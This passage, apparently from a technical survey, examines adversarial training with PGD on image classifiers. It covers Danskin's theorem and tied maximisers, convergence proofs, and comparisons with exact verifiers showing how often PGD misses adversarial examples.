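The failure matters more when a better update exists. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, at 1.0. The parameter gradient is $(1,1)$ at the first and $(1,-2)$ at the second. An update of $-\eta(1,1)$, computed at the first perturbation, lowers the first loss by $2\eta$. The second loss changes by

$$-\eta\,(1,1)\cdot(1,-2) = +\eta$$

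The worst-case loss is the larger of the two, so it rises by $\eta$, however small $\eta$ is. A step of $-\eta(1,0)$ would have lowered both losses by $\eta$.

The update fails here because the two gradients have a negative inner product. In general, stepping against the gradient at one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss if that gradient has a positive inner product with the gradient at every other maximiser. Ties between perturbations with similar parameter gradients therefore do not make the update fail.

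The damage in this example is temporary. Suppose the losses are linear in the parameters, the step size is 0.1, and an exact attack finds the worst perturbation before each update.

| Update | Gradient used | First loss | Second loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | $(1,1)$ | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | $(1,-2)$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | $(1,1)$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

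The first update makes things worse, but it makes the second perturbation the unique maximiser, so the next update corrects for it. Three steps along $(-1,0)$ would also have ended at 0.7.

Random starts can have a similar effect. If PGD returns each of the tied perturbations half the time, the average gradient is $(1,-0.5)$, and a step against it lowers both losses. In this example, both losses fall on average as long as PGD returns the first perturbation between a third and five-sixths of the time.

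### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues propose a method that uses several maximisers at once, which they call Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets out the algorithm:

1. Run PGD from $M$ different starting points, which gives $M$ perturbations of each image.
2. Compute the parameter gradient of the batch loss for each of the $M$ sets of perturbations.
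3. Find the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length.
4. Step against that average, rescaled to length 1.

If $v$ is the shortest weighted average of the $M$ gradients, then $v\cdot g\ge\|v\|^2$ for each gradient $g$. A small step against $v$ therefore lowers all $M$ losses, unless $v$ is zero, in which case no direction lowers them all. In the example above, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give $v=(1,0)$. The three alternating updates used the two gradients in the same proportions.

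The practical algorithm has weaker support than the theory behind it. It treats all $M$ end points as tied even if some have a lower loss, and the runs may all miss a maximiser. It also uses one set of weights for the whole batch, although different images may need different weights. The $M$ searches and $M$ parameter gradients multiply the computation needed for each update.

Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD on CIFAR-10, using networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance across the batch). They report that robustness rose faster with DDi early in training, and that training was more stable. For networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better. They admit that current theory can't explain this.

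ReLUs and batch normalisation both break the theorem's assumptions. ReLUs make the parameter gradient discontinuous. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of all the others in the batch, so the inner problem no longer separates into one maximisation per image. This explains why DDi loses its guarantee on such networks, but not why PGD does better there. Cevher concedes in the lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

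A test on text gives another reason for caution. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* applied DDi to a film-review classifier, running three PGD searches of three steps each on the vectors that represent the words. The classifier's accuracy was 61% under an attack that substitutes words and 67% under one that misspells them, compared with about 20% under each for an undefended classifier. But DDi had raised the model's average probability for its chosen class to 99.97%, and the attacks could no longer use such extreme probabilities to find which changes helped. When the attacker rescaled the model's scores to make the probabilities less extreme, both accuracies fell to 23%.

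The cause was rescaling the gradient to length 1, which made ordinarily trained models just as overconfident. With five PGD steps per search, DDi kept 31% and 33% after the correction, while PGD training with the same rescaling kept 25% and 26%. DDi may therefore have a real advantage here, but its results varied by about five percentage points between runs, and it used three times as many searches.

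### When to expect ties

Exact ties matter because training tends to create them. Each update pushes down the highest peak of the loss, and once that peak has dropped to the level of the next one, the two are tied. The third update in the table ended in such a tie. If $\phi$ has a minimum where the parameter gradient at some maximiser isn't zero, there must be a tie at that minimum, because otherwise a step against that gradient would lower $\phi$ further.

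In linear regression with squared loss, for example, two opposite corners of the $\ell_\infty$ box tie for the highest loss when the clean error $r$ is zero, and the loss gradients at these corners with respect to the model's constant term have opposite signs. Training that brings $r$ closer to zero moves the model towards this tie.

In a linear classifier, ties in the $\ell_\infty$ box appear when a weight is exactly zero, because the attacker can then move the corresponding pixel anywhere in its range without changing the loss. The choice still affects the parameter gradient, since the gradient with respect to a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. PGD started from the clean image leaves the pixel unchanged because its input gradient is zero, whereas a random start gives it an arbitrary value.

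Near-ties are probably more common than exact ones. Suppose the second perturbation in the two-parameter example starts with a loss $\Delta$ below that of the first. The same update then lowers the worst-case loss if $\eta<\Delta$ and raises it if $\eta>\Delta$. Danskin's theorem applies because the maximiser is unique, but it only describes steps too small to make the second perturbation the maximiser. With $\Delta=0.001$ and $\eta=0.01$, training behaves almost as if the two were tied.

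Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs on the same image end at points that are far apart but have similar losses. In a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher uses a similar plot to argue that optimised perturbations are typically not unique. This is good evidence that the points PGD finds can have nearly equal losses. It is weaker evidence that their parameter updates conflict, because distant perturbations can still have parameter gradients that point in similar directions.

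Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, describe a more extreme case in which the attacker maximises the error count. Every misclassified point in the ball is then a maximiser, so there can be infinitely many. Cross-entropy breaks most of these ties because it is highest where the model gives the correct class the lowest probability.

### When the search stops short

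PGD may return a point that isn't close to any maximiser, and an update computed there can be useless. Liang and colleagues illustrate the risk with a single ReLU, squared loss and one training point, at 0 with label 0:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{-1\le\delta\le1} \; \max(\theta\delta,\,0)^2$$

At $\theta=1$ the worst perturbation is $\delta=1$, where the loss is 1 and the parameter gradient is 2. At $\delta=0$ the input gradient is zero, so a search can stop there. If it does, training makes no progress because the parameter gradient is also zero, even though the worst-case loss is 1.

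The interval from −1 to 0 is flat, so PGD fails from half of all random starts. The other half lead to $\delta=1$ and give the correct update. Training with a new random start each time therefore still drives $\theta$ to zero, at about half the speed. Starting from the clean image every time would leave $\theta$ stuck at 1.

Training on a local maximum can also increase the worst-case loss. Suppose the two perturbations from the earlier example have losses of 0.65 and 0.75, as in the two-pixel case, and PGD returns the one with the lower loss, where the parameter gradient is $(1,1)$. With a step size of 0.01, the update lowers the loss there to 0.63 but raises the true maximum to 0.76. If PGD kept returning the same local maximum, the training loss would keep falling while the worst-case loss kept rising.

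PGD can prevent this without finding the true maximum every time. If it finds it with probability $p$, the average change in the loss there is $\eta(1-6p)$, which is negative once $p$ exceeds one-sixth. The threshold depends on the two gradients, and if their inner product is positive, even updates at the local maximum help reduce the loss.

Mądry and colleagues give a different argument for using local maxima. A local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so they apply their corollary to an attacker confined to that region. When the maximiser in the region is unique, this correctly shows that the update lowers the worst-case loss in that region. The argument does not cover the rest of the ball, where the true maximum lies in the last example.

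ReLUs cause a further problem because they can put kinks in the loss, and a search for a maximum can lead straight to a kink. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will never land on one because these points have measure zero. An example where the search does lead to a kink is the loss $1-|\delta+b|$, where $b$ is a parameter and $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1. Two ReLUs with negative output weights can produce this shape. If $b$ is also between −1 and 1, the attacker's best choice is $\delta=-b$, exactly at the kink. The worst-case loss is 1 for every such $b$, so its derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. However close $\delta$ is to the kink, the parameter gradient is +1 on one side and −1 on the other.

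Liang and colleagues give a version of Danskin's theorem for losses with kinks, but it excludes peaks like this one, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks in general.

A training step that uses PGD's approximate maximiser still lowers the worst-case loss if there is a single true maximiser and PGD gets close enough to it. PGD's point is close enough if the parameter gradient there differs from the gradient at the true maximiser by less than the length of the latter. Sinha and colleagues use a heavy distance penalty that ensures both conditions for smooth networks, but neither is easy to check for the ordinary inner problem.

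### Bounds for whole training runs

A training run can succeed even if some updates raise the worst-case loss, as the update in the two-perturbation example did. A short proof covers losses that are convex in the parameters. The worst-case loss $\phi$ is then convex too, and the parameter gradient at any exact maximiser is a subgradient of $\phi$, meaning it defines a linear lower bound on $\phi$ that is exact at the current parameters. A small step against a subgradient may raise $\phi$, but it always brings the parameters closer to the minimiser.

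The calculation holds for any attack. Let $\delta_t$ be the perturbation it returns at update $t$, let $g_t$ be the parameter gradient there, and let $\theta^*$ be the most robust parameters. The squared distance to $\theta^*$ changes by

$$-2\eta\, g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

By convexity, $g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)$ is at least the loss at $\theta_t$ minus the loss at $\theta^*$, both measured at $\delta_t$. The loss at $\theta^*$ can't exceed $\phi(\theta^*)$. If the starting distance is $D$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, adding up $T$ updates gives

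$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta_t, x+\delta_t, y) \;\le\; \phi(\theta^*) + \frac{D^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

With a small step size and enough updates, the last two terms become negligible. The average loss under the attack is then no higher than the best achievable worst-case loss.

The left-hand side measures only the loss against the attack used in training. An attack that always returned the clean image would satisfy the same bound, and the model might have no robustness at all. To bound the average worst-case loss, we have to add the average gap between the true inner maximum and the loss the attack reached. If PGD falls short by 0.05 on average, the bound rises by 0.05. It doesn't matter whether PGD returns the same maximiser each time, or whether there are ties.

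Very wide neural networks are nearly linear in their parameters close to their starting weights, so their training loss is nearly convex there, even though neural networks aren't convex in their parameters in general. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) use this in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* to prove that adversarial training brings the loss against the chosen attack close to the optimal worst-case loss. They also show that this optimal loss is close to zero, but this second proof requires the network's width to be exponential in the input dimension and an unusual activation function.

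In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) reduce the required width to a polynomial in the input dimension and cover two-layer ReLU networks. They assume that the training images are well separated relative to the attack radius. The key step shows that a ReLU network near its starting weights can approximate a step function, so it can give the right answer throughout the ball around each training image.

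Neither theorem assumes or shows that the attack finds a maximum. The theorems are also hard to apply to the networks people use, because they cover only training in which the weights stay near their starting values. Wang and colleagues found that every network was fragile in a similar regime, so the robust networks in these proofs must need to be wider or have weights that move further.

Mianjy and Arora avoid this restriction for separable data and do analyse the attack, but their guarantee is for a narrower class of perturbations.

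*AT-Field* proves that gradient descent can cycle instead of converging when images in different batches interact in certain ways. It proposes putting such images in the same batch so that one update accounts for all of them.

### Linear classifiers with an exact adversary

The worst perturbation against a linear classifier has a closed form, so the outer problem can be studied alone. Even with this exact attack, training can fail if it refits the model completely after each attack. Balcan and colleagues prove that these alternating best responses may never converge in a statistical model where some features are weaker than the attack radius.

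One image is enough to show the mechanism. Let it have two values, $(0.3, 0.2)$, and the label +1, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.25. The attacker can then reverse the sign of the second value but not the first. Assume each refit makes the weights proportional to the perturbed image, as gradient descent from zero does here.

| Weights | Image after the attack | Margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.05 |
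| (1, −1) | (0.05, 0.45) | −0.40 |
| (1, 9) | (0.05, −0.05) | −0.40 |
| (1, −1) | (0.05, 0.45) | −0.40 |

From the second row on, the model alternates between two classifiers, and the attack fools both. The weights (1, 0), which ignore the second value, would have kept a margin of 0.05. Balcan and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium, which is robust, but alternating best responses may not reach it.

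Small gradient steps avoid this cycle because the worst-case loss is convex in the weights. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* uses this convexity to build solvers that are much faster than methods designed for deep networks. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for logistic regression on linearly separable data, gradient descent approaches the robust maximum-margin direction, which has the largest margin after the worst perturbation. But the proof requires a step size exponentially small in $\sqrt d$, or about $10^{-24}$ for a CIFAR-10 image if we set the constant to one.

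Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove the same convergence for any constant step size. They assume that a linear classifier can separate the classes even after the worst perturbations. One of their examples has two images of the same class, $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$, with $\epsilon=1/4$. Ordinary training converges to the direction (0.89, 0.45). The attacker can reduce the first image's second value to zero, so adversarial training converges to (1, 0).

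Convergence is extremely slow. After $t$ updates, the distance from the final direction in this example is about $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. If this asymptotic formula is accurate by a million updates, the distance is still 0.19 at that point. Feng and Paudice prove that no better general rate is possible.

The loss behaves worse than in ordinary training. For a fixed dataset, it falls roughly as $1/t$. But for any attack radius and any number of updates, there is a dataset on which the loss stays above its optimum by a constant that depends only on the radius. The loss can also rise infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step.

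The image $(0.3, 0.2)$ shows how an exact adversary can still produce such a rise. For a positive $w_1$, the margin after the attack is

$$0.05\,w_1 + 0.2\,w_2 - 0.25\,|w_2|$$

This is highest when $w_2$ is zero. Suppose $w_2$ is 0.01 and an update changes each weight by 0.05, raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ to −0.04. The change in $w_1$ adds 0.0025 to the margin, but the change in $w_2$ subtracts 0.0175, so the loss rises. The update was computed for an attacker who lowers the second value, but once $w_2$ is negative, the attacker raises it instead.

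Feng and Paudice also trained neural networks and measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. In ordinary training with step size $\eta$, sharpness rises until it hovers around $2/\eta$. In adversarial training it rose at first and then fell, with oscillations, to well below that level. They held the perturbations fixed while measuring it, as is standard, because accounting for the attacker's response would take too much computation. This measurement misses kinks where the attacker switches from one perturbation to another. In Cevher's example, $\phi(\theta)=|\theta|$, the sharpness would be zero on both sides of the minimum, yet updates with a constant step size can keep jumping across it.

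## Comparisons with exact solvers

The proofs so far don't establish how often PGD misses an adversarial example on a trained network. To count the misses, we need to know whether the ball around each image contains an adversarial example. A stronger attack, such as the semidefinite program of Awasthi and colleagues, finds some of the examples PGD misses but can miss others. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

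Incomplete verifiers are faster, but they allow for outputs that the network can't produce, so they fail to certify some robust images. The gap between an attack's error rate and an incomplete verifier's bound therefore includes both the adversarial examples the attack missed and the robust images the verifier couldn't certify. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured each part separately. On one MNIST network, PGD produced an error rate of 4.11%, and the best earlier certificates showed only that the true rate was at most 5.82%. Using a complete verifier, they found that the true rate was 4.38%. PGD had missed adversarial examples for 0.27% of the test images, and the rest of the gap came from loose certificates.

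### One ReLU as linear constraints

Tjeng and colleagues write the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The $\ell_\infty$ box and the weighted sums between layers are already linear, so only the ReLUs have to be converted to this form.

Suppose a ReLU receives $t$ and outputs $z=\max(0,t)$, and $t$ stays between $l$ and $u$ for every perturbation in the box, with $l<0<u$. A new variable $a$ records whether the unit is on (1) or off (0). The constraints are

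$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge t,\qquad z\le u\,a,\qquad z\le t-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

If $a=0$, the first and third constraints force $z=0$, and the second then requires $t\le 0$. If $a=1$, the second and fourth force $z=t$, and the first then requires $t\ge 0$. In both cases the remaining constraint holds automatically, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly.

For example, let $t=0.5+10\delta_1-5\delta_2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. Then $t$ ranges from −1 to 2, and the upper limits on $z$ are $2a$ and $t+1-a$. At $t=0.5$ the only solution is $a=1$ and $z=0.5$. If $a$ could be a fraction, $a=0.5$ would allow any $z$ between 0.5 and 1. Relaxing $a$ this way gives an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve but permits impossible outputs.

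The solver uses these relaxed programs to avoid trying every on-off pattern. If no wrong class can overtake the correct one even in the relaxed program, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver picks a ReLU, sets its $a$ to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and repeats the test on both. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

But many ReLUs never switch inside the box, and these need no $a$. If the constant in the example were 2 instead of 0.5, $t$ would always be positive and $z$ would equal $t$. The MNIST network with the exact error of 4.38% has 4,804 ReLUs, but on average the verifier had to allow for switching in only 121 of them. It decided more than 95% of the images without splitting any cases.

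Tjeng and colleagues checked only whether a misclassification exists, so their results show how often PGD finds adversarial examples but not how close it gets to the inner maximum. A mixed-integer program could also find each wrong class's largest lead over the correct class, but it can't directly maximize cross-entropy, which is not piecewise linear.

### What PGD missed on MNIST

The cleanest comparison uses four convolutional networks of the same design, each trained for a different $\ell_\infty$ radius and attacked at that radius. Tjeng and colleagues trained a fifth network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, against PGD at a radius of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.1. For all five networks, the verifier determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within the attack radius.

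The error rates include images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Subtracting these leaves the attackable images, which the network classifies correctly until they are perturbed. The last column, calculated here from the paper's figures, is the increase in error under PGD divided by the true increase.

| Network | Radius | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Attackable images PGD found |
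|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |
| PGD-trained | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |

At a radius of 0.4, robust accuracy measured with this PGD attack was 60.8%, but the true figure was 51.0%.

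The four convolutional networks were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which favours networks that are easy to verify, and were never trained against PGD. A network of the same design trained against PGD at radius 0.1 was much harder to verify. About 546 of its ReLUs could switch, and verification took 136 seconds per image on average instead of 3.5. PGD produced an error rate of 4.10% on this network. The verifier found 4.21%, but left another 3% of images undecided after 20 minutes each. Since the clean error was 0.96%, PGD found between 50% and 97% of the correctly classified images that could be attacked.

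The only exact figure for a PGD-trained network in this set is 88%, for a network with 400 ReLUs. Its training also penalised large first-layer weights in a way that pushes many of them to zero. Tjeng and colleagues found that setting small weights to zero made another network easier to verify.

### Misses near the edge of the ball

A complete verifier can also find the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the attackable images by this distance and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the radius of the ball.

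This makes sense because if the nearest adversarial example is barely inside the ball, the misclassified region is probably small and fewer starting points lead to it. But PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger radii when the nearest adversarial example was equally far away, so the larger ball alone probably doesn't explain the falling success rates in the table. Training for a larger radius seems to have made the loss harder to search.

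Tjeng and colleagues point out that a training method could exploit this weakness. A network whose adversarial examples all lay just inside the ball would appear robust when tested with PGD, even though it was not.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much larger a gradient attack's perturbations are than the smallest that would succeed. They used Reluplex, an early verifier by Katz and colleagues, on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units. For each of ten images and each of its nine wrong labels, they first ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient-based search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. They then used Reluplex to test smaller and smaller boxes around the image until they had found the true minimum perturbation size to within 0.001.

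In the 38 of 90 cases that Reluplex finished, the nearest adversarial example was on average about 12% closer in $\ell_\infty$ distance than the one the attack found. An equally good search with a fixed radius of 0.3 would typically miss only images whose nearest adversarial example was between about 0.27 and 0.3 away, which fits the pattern that Tjeng and colleagues saw with PGD.

Some failures were much larger than the average. In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, because the attack had settled in a worse local minimum. Gradient descent found the nearest example when it started with a small step towards it, but random initial steps didn't help much. When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly on that image for others.

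Carlini and colleagues then trained the same small network against PGD. Reluplex finished 35 cases on both versions, and in these the average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165. This is direct evidence that PGD training can produce real robustness, not just resistance to the attack used in training. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the nearest example moved closer, by 12.8% on average.

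The attack's average gap was 12% before PGD training and 11% after it, so there was no sign that training had made the network harder to search. However, the cases Reluplex finished were probably the easier ones. On the original network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in those cases and 0.063 over all 90.

### Three causes and their corrections

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three reasons PGD and FGSM overestimate robust accuracy and proposes a correction for each.

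One cause of failure is a loss so close to zero that the computer can't calculate its gradient accurately. Using only the gradient's sign for each step doesn't restore information lost to rounding. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the highest class score led the next by 18.7 on average for images where FGSM failed, and by 7.2 where it succeeded. The correction computes the loss as if the second most likely class were the target, which makes the loss large again. With this change, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 6.26% to 0.10% on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation.

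Another cause is that a perturbation can switch ReLUs on or off, or switch which value a max-pooling unit selects. The gradient at the starting point doesn't account for these changes. In one network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 8% of the ReLUs and 21% of the max-pooling units. The correction replaces both functions with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, but still tests the perturbed image on the original network.

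The last cause is stopping PGD too early. A network trained with an increasingly heavy penalty on large weights kept 7.11% accuracy after five PGD steps but less than 0.1% after 100. Lee and Chandrakasan start PGD in a direction where the gradient changes quickly. This takes two extra gradient computations, but with the total held at five, it reduced accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%.

These problems can distort comparisons between models. Under an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 1, a network appeared 10.14 percentage points more robust than one a sixteenth as wide, but correcting the attack cut the difference to 0.41 points. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was much less affected. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 65.58% to 64.82%.

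Lee and Chandrakasan also attacked three networks that Tjeng and colleagues had checked with their verifier, so we can calculate how much of the gap the corrections closed. The table gives the share of known attackable images that each attack found. Lee and Chandrakasan ran both of their attacks five times on each image.

| Network | PGD by Tjeng and colleagues | PGD by Lee and Chandrakasan | Corrected PGD |
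|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, radius 0.3 | 66% | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | 82% | 82% | 97% |

The verifier left up to 0.36% of the images undecided on these networks. If all those images had adversarial examples, the 97% would fall to 90%. Most of the improvement came from smoothing the ReLUs on MNIST and from changing the loss on CIFAR-10.

Lee and Chandrakasan trained an MNIST network for radius 0.4, using the same design and training code as the network on which Tjeng and colleagues' PGD attack had found only 57% of attackable images. The two networks had similar exact error rates, 47.6% and 49.0%, but ordinary PGD with five starts missed only 2.6% of all test images, compared with 9.8% for Tjeng and colleagues' attack. The 57% may therefore be due more to the settings of that attack than to PGD in general. Corrections reduced the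 misses to 1.7%, and Lee and Chandrakasan acknowledge that other causes may explain the rest.

### Newer verifiers and larger networks

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large comparison. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came a close second.

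Alpha-beta-CROWN calculates linear upper and lower bounds on each layer's outputs and passes them to the next layer, instead of giving the whole network to a general-purpose solver. It tightens the bounds by gradient ascent. If the bounds still don't settle whether an adversarial example exists, it splits ReLUs into on and off cases, as a mixed-integer solver does. Graphics processors can handle many of these cases at once.

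One entrant, SuperSimple, is a useful comparison because it searches for violations only with PGD. A violation is an allowed input that breaks the required property, such as an adversarial example when the property is an image classifier's robustness.

| Benchmark | Violations PGD found | Most found by any tool |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 35 | 39 |
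| Fully connected image classifiers | 126 | 127 |
| Image classifiers trained for certification | 11 | 11 |
| PGD-trained text classifiers | 662 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 |
| Networks that encode logic formulas | 34 | 50 |
| Networks with hidden violations | 0 | 45 |

On the four image benchmarks, PGD found 205 of 210 known adversarial examples, or 98%. It missed about a third of the violations on networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, which resemble the construction in the hardness proof. It also missed all the violations in SoundnessBench, which was designed to hide them from attacks like PGD. These last two results don't give a miss rate for networks trained in the usual way.

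The 98% may also be too high, because it counts only adversarial examples that some tool found. On CIFAR-100, alpha-beta-CROWN left 40 of the 200 images undecided within the 100-second time limit. If all 40 had adversarial examples, PGD's share on that benchmark would fall from 100% to 45%.

A benchmark of two small vision transformers gives a stricter test of a long PGD search. Both networks trained mainly against PGD. The designers removed every image that PGD could attack at a radius of 1/255 with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, along with images that were easy to certify. No verifier found an adversarial example for any of the 200 images that remained, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of them robust. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the competition can reject a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample.)

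A similar filter was less reliable on networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid. The designers chose problems on which a simple PGD attack found no violation, but verifiers found violations in six of the 69 problems.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some allow changes to only a single pixel, so the problems were easier than one would expect from the network's size. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters.

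A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained to be certifiable. Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 5% of the images undecided overall and 14% on the worst network. The competition's CIFAR-10 networks at the usual radius of 8/255 were all trained to be certifiable. The competition therefore provides no miss rate for large PGD-trained classifiers at that radius, which are the models whose robustness researchers most often estimate with PGD.

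## Experiments with restarts, step counts and step sizes

When a network is too large for a verifier, researchers usually check PGD by adding steps, restarting it from more random points or changing the step size, then seeing whether the result changes.

### Many maxima with similar losses

In the best-known experiments of this kind, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, starting each run from a new random point in the $\ell_\infty$ box. The loss rose in much the same way each time and soon levelled off. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from each dataset, continuing every run until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers. This held for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained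 ones.

The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the box (about 6.9 in a full MNIST box, whose opposite corners are 16.8 apart), and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The box therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height. Deng and colleagues offer a partial explanation from their theory of networks with random weights, in which scaling down the inputs brings the losses at the local maxima closer together.

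Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only input gradients, will find significantly better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker can break it in polynomial time. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, and claimed only that first-order methods would struggle to find them.

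### Longer attacks on the same networks

Their accuracy figures vary more than one would expect from the loss histograms. On the MNIST network, which classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, they measured the following robust accuracies at $\epsilon=0.3$.

| Steps | One run per image | 20 restarts per image |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

A single 40-step run, the search used in training, found adversarial examples for 5.6% of the test images. The strongest attack in the table found them for 9.5%, so the training search missed at least 41% of the images that an attacker could exploit. On CIFAR-10, the 7-step search used in training reduced accuracy from 87.3% on clean images to 50.0%, and a 20-step search reduced it to 45.8%. The 7-step search therefore missed at least 10% of the exploitable images.

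The extra steps probably helped partly because a pixel can move all the way across the box in 100 steps but not in 40. The landscape experiments ran until the loss levelled off, so they don't show how close the shorter searches used in training come to a maximum.

A narrow range of losses can also contain the threshold for misclassification. With two classes, the threshold is 0.693, so if the runs on an image end at losses between 0.65 and 0.75, some of them fool the model and others don't. If a single run succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of 20 independent runs succeeds 88% of the time.

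Mądry and colleagues released an MNIST network for others to attack and kept a public leaderboard, the *mnist challenge* (2017). Their own 100-step PGD attack lowered the network's accuracy to 92.52%, or to 89.62% with 50 restarts. The best later entry, from 2021, lowered it to 88.00%. That attack and several close behind it follow gradients, including a version of PGD with better-chosen starting points (88.13%). Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 88.25%.

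Nearly four years of outside attempts therefore found adversarial examples for only another 1.6% of the images. The conjecture held up fairly well on this network, as long as "PGD" means many long runs, since a single 100-step run was 4.5 points short of the best attack.

### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

The basin of a maximum is the set of starting points from which PGD climbs to it. Random restarts tend to find maxima with large basins. If a basin fills a share $q$ of the box, $N$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-q)^N$. If 100,000 runs find no maximum much higher than the rest, we can be 95% confident that the basins of all such maxima together fill less than about 0.003% of the box.

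Random starts can still miss a wide basin in high dimensions. Suppose a basin is a box that covers 98% of the range of each of MNIST's 784 pixels. It fills only about one ten-millionth of the search region, so there is about a 99% chance that 100,000 random starts would all miss it.

Runs can also agree because they share a fault, in which case more restarts would only make the wrong answer look more certain. In the three-class linear example, every run that fully maximises cross-entropy ends at the same correctly classified point. With the hinge loss, runs on a confidently classified image may not move at all.

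*On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware* (2018) describes four malware detectors, each trained against a different search method and then attacked with all four. The attacks started from one malware sample and from 200 random points in its set of allowed changes. Three detectors kept losses close to zero against every search, but the fourth resisted only the search it was trained against. Repeated runs of that search alone would all have suggested that the fourth detector was robust.

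### A search that doesn't follow the loss

A different kind of search can reveal what PGD misses from every start. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack*, built one for ReLU networks, which are linear within each region of the input space. To attack a test image, it

1. takes a training image from another class and finds a point on the line between the two images where the prediction changes;
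2. picks a random point near the closest adversarial example so far and identifies the linear region around it;
3. solves a quadratic program for the closest adversarial example in that region;
4. keeps the result if it improves on the best so far, and returns to step 2.

The search examines 400 or 500 regions from each of several starting images. Croce and colleagues compared it with PGD, which took 40 steps of size $\epsilon/4$ from either one start or 10,000. All the attacks used the $\ell_2$ norm and the first 500 test images. The table gives some of the robust accuracies they measured.

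| Network | $\ell_2$ radius | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for $\ell_\infty$ | 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| MNIST, trained for $\ell_\infty$ | 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
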